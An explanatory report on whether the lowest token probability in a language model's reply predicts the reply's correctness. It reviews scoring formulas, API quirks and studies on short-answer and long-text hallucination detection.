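# Does the lowest token probability in a language model's reply track the quality of the reply?

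## What do token probabilities measure, and what makes a reply good?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its replies in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one as it goes. These probabilities are available before anyone has read the reply, and storing them takes almost no effort. Checking the reply takes more, since it requires a person, a reference work or a second model. Can we use the probabilities to judge whether an unchecked reply is good?

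Some developers already treat token probabilities as a sign of a reply's quality. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for programmers who use Google's models, Dong (2025) suggests averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities in an answer and using the result as a confidence score. A cruder method uses only the lowest token probability. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of confidence measures for AI-written code, explains the intuition that one improbable token may be a sign of an unreliable answer.

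### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

The pieces are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

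$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a toy case in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and only four words can follow. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns them into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one of the four, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and starts again. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

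Programmers usually work with the natural logarithms of token probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, which soon becomes inconveniently small, so it is easier to add their logarithms. A token's log-probability (often called a "logprob") is never above 0, and 0 means a probability of 1.

| Token log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
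| −0.03 | 97% |
| −0.11 | 90% |
| −0.69 | 50% |
| −1.61 | 20% |
| −2.30 | 10% |
| −4.61 | 1% |
| −6.91 | 0.1% |

Each further drop of 2.3 in log-probability divides the probability by ten. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), another guide for programmers, a model sorts news headlines by topic. For a headline about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra, the label "Art" gets a log-probability of −0.03, or 97%, and "Sports" gets −4.28, or 1.4%.

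People who talk about a reply's "lowest logits" nearly always mean its lowest log-probabilities. Some researchers use the term loosely too. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, write "token logits" for what they define as log-probabilities. The distinction matters when taking a minimum over a reply, because log-probabilities have the same meaning at every position and raw logits don't. In the textbook example, every log-probability equals the logit minus 2.01, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The denominator is different at the next position, so the same logit can correspond to a quite different probability. Adding 100 to all the logits at one position wouldn't change the probabilities there.

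Token probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely token. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the program uses to pick its words. Figures from two systems are comparable only if both follow that convention.

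Outsiders often cannot see a model's token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the reachable services returned log-probabilities. Access to some newer commercial models seems patchy, though the evidence is users' complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message to the effect that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models (those that work through a problem before replying), while others get them from some GPT-5 versions with reasoning switched off. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older 2.5 Flash did. Even when log-probabilities are available, they vary between identical requests, because other users' requests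 and differences in hardware affect the calculation. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log-probability of a given next token drifted around its average. A cutoff set to the third decimal place would therefore be more precise than the measurements justify.

### Likely wording and true statements

A token probability measures how likely a token is to come next, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities across a whole reply gives the probability that the reply "follows x, according to the training data", in the words of Lin, Trivedi and Sun, where x is the prompt. For a modern chatbot, "training data" has to cover more than web text, because after the model has learned to predict that text, developers train it further on example answers and people's preferences. Even so, the probabilities reflect truth only indirectly, to the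 extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the difference between plausibility and truth with a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is an excellent prediction after "tuna", and a phone keyboard should offer it. But if a model makes up the whole sentence, the sentence will almost always be false, even though every word is plausible.

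Two sentences on one subject show how far apart likelihood and truth can drift:

- If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck.
- Smash a mirror and broken glass is chiefly what you will own.

The first sentence is false but predictable, since hardly any word but "luck" can follow "seven years of bad". The second is true and easy to understand, but "chiefly" is unexpected there, and a model would very likely give it a low probability. A measure based on the least likely token would therefore tend to score the true sentence lower than the false one.

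The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave the mirror superstition as an answer in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The researchers call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that the model's training text makes likely. In one test, they computed the probability of prepared true and false answers under each model, to see which kind was more probable. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. These are old models, and the researchers wrote the questions to provoke this fault, discarding many that GPT-3 reliably got right. The result therefore shows that likelihood can be worthless as a guide to truth on some questions, but not how common such questions are in ordinary use.

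In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) split a sentence's probability into the probability that someone expresses its message and the probability that the message takes that form. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical, because people write about men far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. GPT-2, a still older model, assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because texts rarely mention more than one moon.

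Hu and colleagues then tested the idea on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When two sentences carried nearly the same message, the gap in their log-probabilities tended to follow the gap in how acceptable people judged them to be. When sentences were not matched for message, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly. The study tested grammar, so applying it to truth is only an analogy, but it suggests that a single cutoff on raw probability would not reliably separate good answers from bad ones across unrelated questions.

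In a similar example from OpenAI's guide, a model judged whether an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article only partly covered, the model still gave more than 99% probability to its answers, "False" for one and "True" for the other. OpenAI concludes that this probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

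### What a good reply is good at

"Good", like "likely", can mean several things. One is correctness, or agreement with the facts, which is the easiest for researchers to test because they can ask questions with known answers. Another is faithfulness, or agreement with a source the model is given, such as an article to summarise. A reply can be faithful but incorrect, since a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. Kalai and Vempala note the matching distinction between closed-domain hallucination, where a model adds things that its source lacks, and open-domain hallucination, where no source is given.

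Dong's case for average log-probability is about faithfulness. He uses a made-up collection of facts to compare answers written with the right passage, with a poor one and with none. The answer written with the right passage scored highest. This is encouraging, but three scenarios show only that the score changes when the source material improves. A developer would also want to know how often high-scoring answers are unsupported.

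Relevance is a separate standard. Lin, Trivedi and Sun give the example of a question about Harry's age that is answered with the statement that Harry practises witchcraft. The answer fits the accompanying text but doesn't mention his age. *TruthfulQA* counts "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so Lin, Hilton and Evans also scored whether answers were informative. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

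A helpful reply gets the person closer to what they are trying to do, whether by explaining, warning or asking a question. Helpfulness can conflict with correctness when the model does not know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A guess looks helpful and is sometimes right, but someone asking about a drug dose would be better served by "I don't know" than by a fluent wrong number.

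A high probability may be a bad sign when a reply is judged by how interesting it is. Jurafsky and Martin explain that text that always takes the most likely next token is generic and often repetitive, and that for most tasks people prefer some randomness. Too much randomness also hurts, because although each rare token is improbable, there are so many that unrestricted sampling picks one often enough to produce weird sentences. If so, the most enjoyable replies lie somewhere in the middle of the probability scale.

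The last standard is human preference, meaning which of two replies people choose when they see both. Developers use such choices to train chatbots. Preference combines the other standards, with weights that vary by person and request, so a measure could predict correctness well and still predict preference badly.

### Three meanings of "track"

Once replies have been marked good or bad, the usual test of a measure is whether it ranks the good ones higher. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen good reply scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. For example, if three right answers score −0.2, −0.9 and −2.5, and two wrong ones score −1.4 and −3.0, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except −2.5 against −1.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing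 gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) computed the likelihood of 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages under 24 open models of modest size. In English the AUROC was 0.73, meaning that a true statement was rated more likely than a false one in nearly three pairs out of four. The average over all eight languages was 0.64, and Hindi's was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Every statement had a matching translation in each language, so the facts were the same throughout. Likelihood therefore carries some information about truth, at least for short statements that somebody else wrote, which are a different case from replies that a model writes itself.

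The same experiment supports the lesson from grammar. Srey and colleagues computed the likelihood of each statement twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones. Ranking statements by the difference between the two likelihoods worked better (0.69 on average) than ranking them by either likelihood alone (0.63 and 0.60). Subtracting one from the other presumably removes much of the wording's effect on likelihood.

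People often rate the quality of replies on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and researchers then report the correlation between ratings and probability scores as a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the two rank orders agree. If four replies score −0.3, −0.8, −1.6 and −2.9 and readers rate them 4, 5, 2 and 3, the top two replies swap places between the rank orders, as do the bottom two, and Spearman's correlation is 0.6. Both correlations measure how far quality tends to rise or fall steadily with probability. If readers prefer replies from the middle of the probability scale, either correlation can be near 0 even though probability and quality are closely related.

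Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A well-calibrated measure can still rank replies poorly. In the English part of Srey and colleagues' experiment, a score based on maximum sequence probability had less than half the calibration error of plain log-likelihood, but it ranked replies worse, with an AUROC of 0.55 against 0.73. Some of the difference in calibration may come from how the researchers converted log-likelihood to a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.

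## How is the lowest-token score calculated?

To rank replies, a developer needs one number for each, but a reply of 200 tokens comes with 200 log-probabilities. The lowest-token score is the smallest of them. For a prompt x and a reply y of n tokens, it is

$$m(y) = \min_{1 \le t \le n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} stands for all the tokens before it. The mean log-probability uses every token instead:

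$$a(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Many researchers report perplexity, which is the exponential of −a(y). *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) points out that perplexity and a(y) select the same reply, because the reply with the highest mean log-probability always has the lowest perplexity.

The bottom-K mean is a compromise. It averages the K smallest log-probabilities in the reply:

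$$b_K(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \in L_K(y)} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here L_K(y) is the set of positions of the K least likely tokens. Setting K to 1 gives the lowest-token score, and setting it to n gives the mean log-probability.

These three formulas score a single reply. The average minimum score covers a set of N replies, y_1 to y_N:

$$M = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m(y_i)$$

"Average minimum token log-probability" could mean either M or the bottom-K mean, b_K. M might show whether a chatbot's replies contained less likely tokens this week than last week, but it can't show which replies to check. The bottom-K mean can help with that because it is calculated separately for each reply. The phrase could also describe a score from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which proposes a method for detecting false statements in model-written text. To score a whole passage,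 the method finds the least likely token in each sentence and averages over the sentences. Anyone who reports an "average minimum" should therefore say what the average runs over.

### A worked example

Take two invented replies of five tokens each.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Lowest-token score | −1.61 | −0.51 |
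| Bottom-2 mean | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.42 | −0.51 |

Reply A has the higher mean, but reply B has the higher minimum. B also has the higher bottom-K mean when K is 1, 2 or 3. The replies tie at K = 4, because 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6⁴. A is ahead at K = 5, so the choice of K determines how many high-probability tokens it takes to make up for a low-probability one.

The average minimum score over both replies is −1.06. Two replies that each had a minimum of −1.06 would give the same figure.

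Averaging log-probabilities can also rank models differently from averaging probabilities. The choice doesn't affect how individual replies rank by their minimum, because the logarithm preserves order. Suppose one model's two replies have minimum probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another's have 0.99 and 0.1. The second model has the higher average probability (0.545 against 0.5) but the lower average log-probability (−1.16 against −0.69), because logarithms give very unlikely tokens much more weight. A fall from 1% to 0.1% lowers the log-probability by 2.3 but the probability by less than 0.01.

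In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) average the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens in a model's written reasoning. They argue that most high-probability tokens are generic and do little to separate strong reasoning from weak. K, the number of tokens averaged, grows with the length of the text, so a 1,000-token text has a K of 100. The choice of formula mattered little for ranking nine models by the quality of their most confident reasoning. When they measured confidence by mean log-probability instead, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.98. They describe their formula as empirically rather than theoretically motivated.

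### Why look at the least likely token?

One wrong name or number can spoil an answer, and averaging over all the tokens can hide it. For example, in a 50-token answer, 49 tokens might have a probability of 0.98 and one, the first digit of a year, a probability of 0.05. The mean log-probability is −0.08, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 92%, while the lowest-token score is −3.00. If the person asked for the year, the lowest-token score is the more useful warning.

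In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) studied programs that turn ordinary sentences, such as a request to set a phone to full volume at 7am on weekdays, into code or formal commands. They used the minimum token probability to identify the most uncertain token in the output. They fed this minimum, along with several other measurements, into a second model that learned to predict how accurate each output was.

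Manakul and colleagues applied the measure to large language models and called it Max(−log p). This is the lowest-token score with its sign reversed, so a high value suggests a worse reply. They reason that a model trained on a lot of text about Lionel Messi will give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many plausible professions, so whichever one the model writes will have a low probability and is more likely to be wrong.

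They tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote and people checked sentence by sentence. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false and recall is the share of false sentences that are flagged. The minimum was not clearly better than the mean, even in this study, which made it popular. The minimum did better at finding false sentences, scoring 0.88 against 0.83 for the mean. Guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences that were false. The mean did better at finding accurate sentences, scoring 0.54 against 0.50 for the minimum, where guessing would score 0.27.

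*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes a more direct case for the minimum. It scores "concepts", meaning the names, dates and other key phrases in a sentence, in three ways: the average of the token probabilities, their normalised product (the nth root of the product of n probabilities) and their minimum. In its example, a model is uncertain who the US president is. It may give "Joe" a low probability, but after "Joe", "Biden" is nearly certain. If the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.98, "Biden" would raise the average to 0.64 and the normalised product to 0.54, but the minimum would stay at 0.3 and still reflect the model's uncertainty about who the president is.

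To test the three scores, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each against web searches. The minimum was the best of the three at finding false concepts. How well it found false sentences depended on which tokens the researchers included. The minimum over all tokens in a sentence had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.568, compared with 0.623 for the minimum over the concept tokens alone. Guessing would score about 0.475, because about 47.5% of GPT-3.5's sentences contained a hallucination. Both results are better than guessing but not good enough to decide which sentences to trust.

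The paper's summary gives a much higher recall, about 88%, but that figure is evidence for searching the web, not for the lowest-token score. Varshney and colleagues built a program that picks out low-scoring concepts, turns each into a question, searches the web for the answer and rewrites the sentence if necessary. In the test that produced the 88%, they sent every concept to the web search, whatever its score.

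Developers can calculate the minimum with uqlm, a library of confidence measures for language models published by the health company CVS Health. Its function "min_probability" returns the lowest token probability in a reply. The function's documentation, *Minimum Token Probability*, credits Manakul and colleagues and describes the token as the reply's "weakest link". The score runs from 0 to 1 because the library does not take the logarithm. CVS Health also calls the measure robust to long replies made up mostly of confident tokens. Those tokens can't dilute a minimum, but a longer reply also has more chances to contain an unlikely token. CVS Health's *White-Box Scorers* explains that such measures need no extra calls to the model, which is their main attraction.

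### The same statistic as a test of memory

Other researchers use almost the same calculation to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens in a text. This is a bottom-K mean with K as a percentage, but the text is usually not the model's own output. An unfamiliar text probably contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, whereas a text from its training data probably doesn't. If the average is above a cutoff, the researchers conclude that the text was in the training data. The method is still a standard baseline, and *Gap-K%* (2026) lists it and a successor, Min-K%++, among the state-of-the-art methods. Min-K%++ measures how many standard deviations each token's log-probability lies from the average expected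 at that position.

This is a reason for caution about using the score to measure quality. If a high bottom-K mean is a sign that a model has seen a text before, it can't also be a clean sign that the text is true. For example, the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck is false, but it would presumably score high on Min-K% Prob because it has been printed so often.

### Choices that change the number

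Two programs can calculate different lowest-token scores for the same reply. Temperature is a common reason. By default, vLLM, a program for running open models, returns log-probabilities from before it applies temperature or repetition penalties. Developers can instead request the values from afterwards, which an older version returned. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program draws the second. Its log-probability is −1.61 before temperature. A temperature of 0.5 lowers its probability to 0.06 and its log-probability to −2.83. A repetition penalty could also make a name look improbable only because the reply had already used it.

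The score also depends on how the model picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a low score means that even the most likely token had a low probability. With sampling, a low score may only mean that the model happened to pick an unlikely token when a much likelier one was available. The minimums of sampled replies to the same prompt therefore differ partly by chance. Some researchers avoid this by recording the probability of the most likely token at each step, whether or not the model wrote it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this when measuring the confidence of AI agents. In the worked example, suppose reply A's 0.2 token was sampled by chance and the most likely token at that position had a probability of 0.7. Recording the most likely tokens would raise A's minimum to 0.7, above B's 0.6, and reverse the ranking.

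The probabilities should also come from the model that wrote the reply. When a company doesn't release them, one workaround is teacher forcing, which means running a second model over the finished text and recording the probability it gives each token. Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA, an open model from Meta. Over whole passages, the lowest-token score from GPT-3's own probabilities had a correlation of 0.58 with human judgements of how inaccurate the passages were. With LLaMA's probabilities, the correlation was −0.23, the opposite of the expected direction. The researchers think this happened because models have different writing habits, so a word that is likely under one model can be unlikely under another.

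Researchers must also choose which tokens to count. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a small model filled in a form with a short answer, a longer answer and formatting symbols around them. The mean log-probability of the short answer separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.80. Averaging over the whole output lowered the AUROC to 0.64.

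Extra tokens affect the minimum only when one of them is less probable than every other token in the reply. Five formatting tokens with a probability of 1 would raise reply A's mean log-probability from −0.42 to −0.21 but not change its minimum. If reply A opened with "Well" at a probability of 0.05, however, its minimum log-probability would fall to −3.00, and the score would no longer depend on the answer. Leaving out irrelevant tokens is therefore even more important for the minimum than for the mean, at least when some of those tokens are unpredictable.

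Researchers have several ways to choose which tokens to score. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" and measures confidence at the first token with real content. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds the answer within the reply and takes the minimum probability over its tokens. Both methods suit short factual answers. A conversational reply often has no single answer to isolate. Picking out its key phrases, as Varshney and colleagues did, requires another model call, which removes some of the score's advantage of needing little computation.

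Whether to include end-of-text markers is a separate decision. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* leaves out such control tokens when their log-probability is exactly 0, which changes a mean but almost never a minimum. A marker with a low probability can lower the minimum, but it may show only that the reply could easily have gone on for another sentence.

Reasoning models raise a similar problem on a larger scale, because they may write thousands of tokens of working before a short answer. Pathak and colleagues include the working in their score. Users of commercial models may be unable to do this because of the limits on log-probabilities for reasoning models. A score from the final answer alone could be misleadingly high, because once the working contains the answer "42", the model assigns a high probability to writing "42" again.

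The score also depends on how a model splits words into tokens. If a name is one token with a probability of 0.25, its lowest log-probability is −1.39. If another model splits the name into two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the name is just as likely, but its lowest log-probability is −0.69. This is one reason it is hard to compare models by their average minimum scores.

The number that a company's service returns may not be a log-probability. According to OpenAI's *chat streaming* reference, a token outside the 20 most likely gets the value −9999.0. This value implies only that the token's probability was at most 1 in 21 (a log-probability of −3.04), since at least 20 other tokens were as likely or likelier. If the lowest-token scores of 999 replies average −1.06 and one more reply scores −9999.0, the average over all 1,000 drops to −11.06.

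Replacing every −9999 with −3.04 would not be safe either. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a 2025 forum thread, a user of two GPT-4o versions found the value on routine brackets and colons, which suggests a fault in the service rather than a surprising token. Log-probabilities can also be missing altogether, which is harder to notice. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports getting an empty list from GPT-5.1 after asking for output in a fixed format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user found that some requests succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. A program that silently skips such replies will average only the rest, so it helps to report how many replies had missing or −9999 values alongside the average.

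## Does the score separate right answers from wrong ones?

The lowest-token score separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well when the answers are short. On long texts it is usually no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers compared the lowest-token score, which they call Min-P, with more than a dozen other ways of spotting wrong answers. One of these was their own method, lowest span confidence, which uses the pair of neighbouring words with the lowest confidence instead of the least likely token, so they had no reason to make the lowest-token score look good.

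### Short answers to factual questions

Qiao and colleagues used four small open chat models, all now more than two years old, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered 2,000 questions from each of four standard collections. Natural Questions (searches that people typed into Google) and TriviaQA (quiz questions) test what a model remembers. SQuAD and CoQA supply a passage to read. CoQA's questions come from a conversation about the passage, and the prompt included all the earlier turns. The models used greedy decoding, so chance played no part in the scores.

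The table gives the lowest-token score's AUROC, with perplexity's AUROC in brackets. Perplexity stands in for mean log-probability because the two rank replies identically.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.76 (0.74) | 0.82 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.73 (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.84 (0.83) | 0.55 (0.34) | 0.57 (0.30) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 (0.56) | 0.78 (0.80) | 0.77 (0.63) | 0.67 (0.58) |
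| Mistral-7B | 0.87 (0.76) | 0.89 (0.80) | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.78 (0.67) |

The lowest-token score beat perplexity in 14 of the 16 tests and narrowly lost the other two, both on TriviaQA. Its average was 0.75, against 0.62 for perplexity. Most of that gap comes from SQuAD and CoQA, the collections with passages, where its lead averaged 0.21 and 0.22 over the four models. Its lead averaged only 0.08 on Natural Questions and 0.02 on TriviaQA.

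Perplexity's AUROC of 0.32 for Llama-2 on CoQA is much worse than guessing, meaning that wrong answers usually had a higher mean log-probability than right ones. The marking may partly explain this. Qiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its meaning closely matched a short reference answer, so a long but correct sentence could be marked wrong. That could also make the lowest-token score look better than it is, because the lowest probability tends to fall as answers get longer. When they marked every answer by a different rule, based on shared words, the lowest-token score's average AUROC stayed at 0.75, but its AUROC for Mistral on Natural Questions dropped from 0.87 to 0.78.

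The results also vary between models. On the same SQuAD questions, the score is close to useless for Qwen2.5 (0.55) but works for the other three models (0.75 to 0.77), so a developer can't assume that a result for one model carries over to another.

With an AUROC of 0.75, a cutoff low enough to spare most correct answers misses many wrong ones, and a stricter cutoff flags more correct ones. When Qiao and colleagues chose a cutoff that caught 80% of wrong answers, it also flagged 40% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 67% of those in the longest quarter. They then chose the best cutoff on one collection and applied it to the others, which is closer to what a developer would have to do. Balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, averaged 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

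Results on other short-answer collections were mixed:

- On PopQA, the lowest-token score averaged 0.82 over three models, slightly ahead of lowest span confidence.
- On WebQuestions, it averaged 0.71.
- On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, it reached 0.77 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.63 for Llama-2 and 0.61 for Gemma-2.
- On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it reached 0.62 for the one model tested.

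On SimpleQA, the lowest token probability was only modestly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though each question has a single brief answer, which ought to suit this score. Short answers therefore don't guarantee that the score works well.

Even so, the lowest-token score did well for how little computation it needs. Semantic entropy, a more elaborate measure, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups. It averaged 0.74 across the 16 main tests, marginally below the lowest-token score, although it used six extra answers per question. In a timing test on 100 questions, generating one answer to each took 11 seconds, and generating the extra answers and comparing them all raised the total to 56 seconds.

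Qiao and colleagues tested whether sampling makes the score less reliable, using 512 TriviaQA answers from each of three models at several temperatures. The average AUROC was 0.73 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.74 at 0.7 and 0.76 at 1.0, so the score did not get worse with more randomness. Perhaps some of the unlikely tokens sampled were themselves the mistakes, which would give those wrong answers a low minimum probability.

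*Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that gives a model several attempts at a question and keeps the answer with the highest confidence score. The researchers tried the minimum token probability, the probability of the whole answer and the inverse of perplexity as the score. The minimum again worked best, on all three test sets, which cover written exam questions, questions about images and questions about videos. Answers with a higher minimum were also more often correct.

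The advantage was smaller in a test on sound recordings. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) gave four open models multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, but removed the choices so that the models had to answer in their own words. Another model judged each answer against a reference answer. Over 16 combinations of model and question set, the lowest-token score averaged an AUROC of 0.69, ranging from 0.63 to 0.76. Perplexity averaged 0.68, and semantic entropy, which needed ten extra answers, averaged 0.70.

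Grace and Wang also tested whether confidence remains informative when the model lacks evidence. On the multiple-choice version, they measured the probability of the most likely first token, which for a one-letter answer is practically the lowest-token score. When the models had both the recording and the question, the average AUROC was 0.74. Removing the question lowered it by only 0.01, probably because the answer choices revealed what was being asked. Removing the recording made the models slightly less confident, but it also lowered the AUROC by 0.11, so their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. A token-probability score may therefore be least reliable when a model is answering without the facts it needs.

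The results for quiz questions don't show that the lowest token probability in a final answer would separate right from wrong answers to mathematics problems, where a short answer can follow a long calculation. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that the tokens of a final answer can be highly likely even when the reasoning before them is faulty. Unlikely tokens in the working may be a better sign of the error.

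### Long texts

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to detect errors in longer texts using four numbers per text, including the minimum token probability. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and deliberately false texts, their best classifiers were 98% accurate for summaries and 95% for answers to questions. But they were just as accurate when the researchers hid the article or question and measured the probabilities of the reply alone. A summary can't be checked without the article, so the classifiers had presumably learned some quirk in how the false texts were made, as Quevedo and colleagues themselves suspected. The classifiers were at most 66% accurate on dialogue and did poorly on a collection of plain true and false statements.

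Qiao and colleagues provide a better test, because they used the lowest-token score directly and compared it with human judgements of real model output. They used replies from two datasets released by other researchers, RAGTruth and FELM. They took 899 replies from RAGTruth, all written from source material, of which people had marked 411 as containing at least one hallucination. They also took 847 open-ended replies from FELM, covering world knowledge, science, writing and recommendations, reasoning and mathematics. People had checked each segment of these replies, and a reply counted as wrong if any segment was false.

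Since these texts already existed, Qiao and colleagues obtained the token probabilities by teacher forcing. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

| Texts | Lowest-token score | Perplexity | Lowest span confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all replies | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth, data turned into prose | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
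| FELM, average of five subjects | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FELM, all replies together | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

On RAGTruth as a whole, the lowest-token score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.43. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.57, but nobody would have known in advance to do that, and it would make the score worse on short answers. It also wouldn't help on summaries, where the score was at chance.

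The score did badly both on answers to questions and on prose written from data, so one odd type of text can't explain the failure. Yet when the answers were short, question answering was the task on which the score did best.

The score fails even on obvious errors, so the subtlety of the errors can't explain its failure. RAGTruth's annotators separated evident errors from subtle ones. The lowest-token score's AUROC was 0.42 for replies with evident unsupported statements and 0.43 for replies that evidently contradicted the source. RAGTruth contains too few subtle errors for us to conclude much about them.

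The least likely token was also a very poor guide to where the error was. In the 411 replies with a hallucination, it fell inside a passage that people had marked in only about 1% of cases. For the three least likely tokens, the figure was about 25%. This jump is surprisingly large, possibly because the least likely token was often something routine and unrelated to the facts, such as an opening word or a formatting mark.

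Some hallucinations hardly lower the token probabilities. One RAGTruth reply explained how to bake hard-boiled eggs in an oven at 300 °F, although the source passages were about boiling eggs and gave no oven instructions. Its perplexity was among the lowest 1% in its group. The pair of neighbouring words with the lowest average probability, about 50%, was "Based on", which is unrelated to the oven instructions.

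Qiao and colleagues picked out the hallucinated replies whose perplexity was no higher than that of a typical correct reply. They then set the lowest-token cutoff to flag 10% of correct replies. This cutoff caught 3.6% of these confident hallucinations and 12.7% of the other hallucinations. Flagging 10% of replies at random would have caught about 10% of each group.

### What makes the long-text results so poor?

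RAGTruth also differs from the short answers in that its annotators judged faithfulness to the source, not truth. A statement they marked as an error may still be true, as the advice to bake eggs at 300 °F may be. A model could reasonably give a high probability to true statements that its source doesn't contain, and a score based on probability would then fail to flag them. This may explain part of the RAGTruth result, but it can't explain the result on FELM, where people judged factual correctness and the lowest-token score still averaged 0.49.

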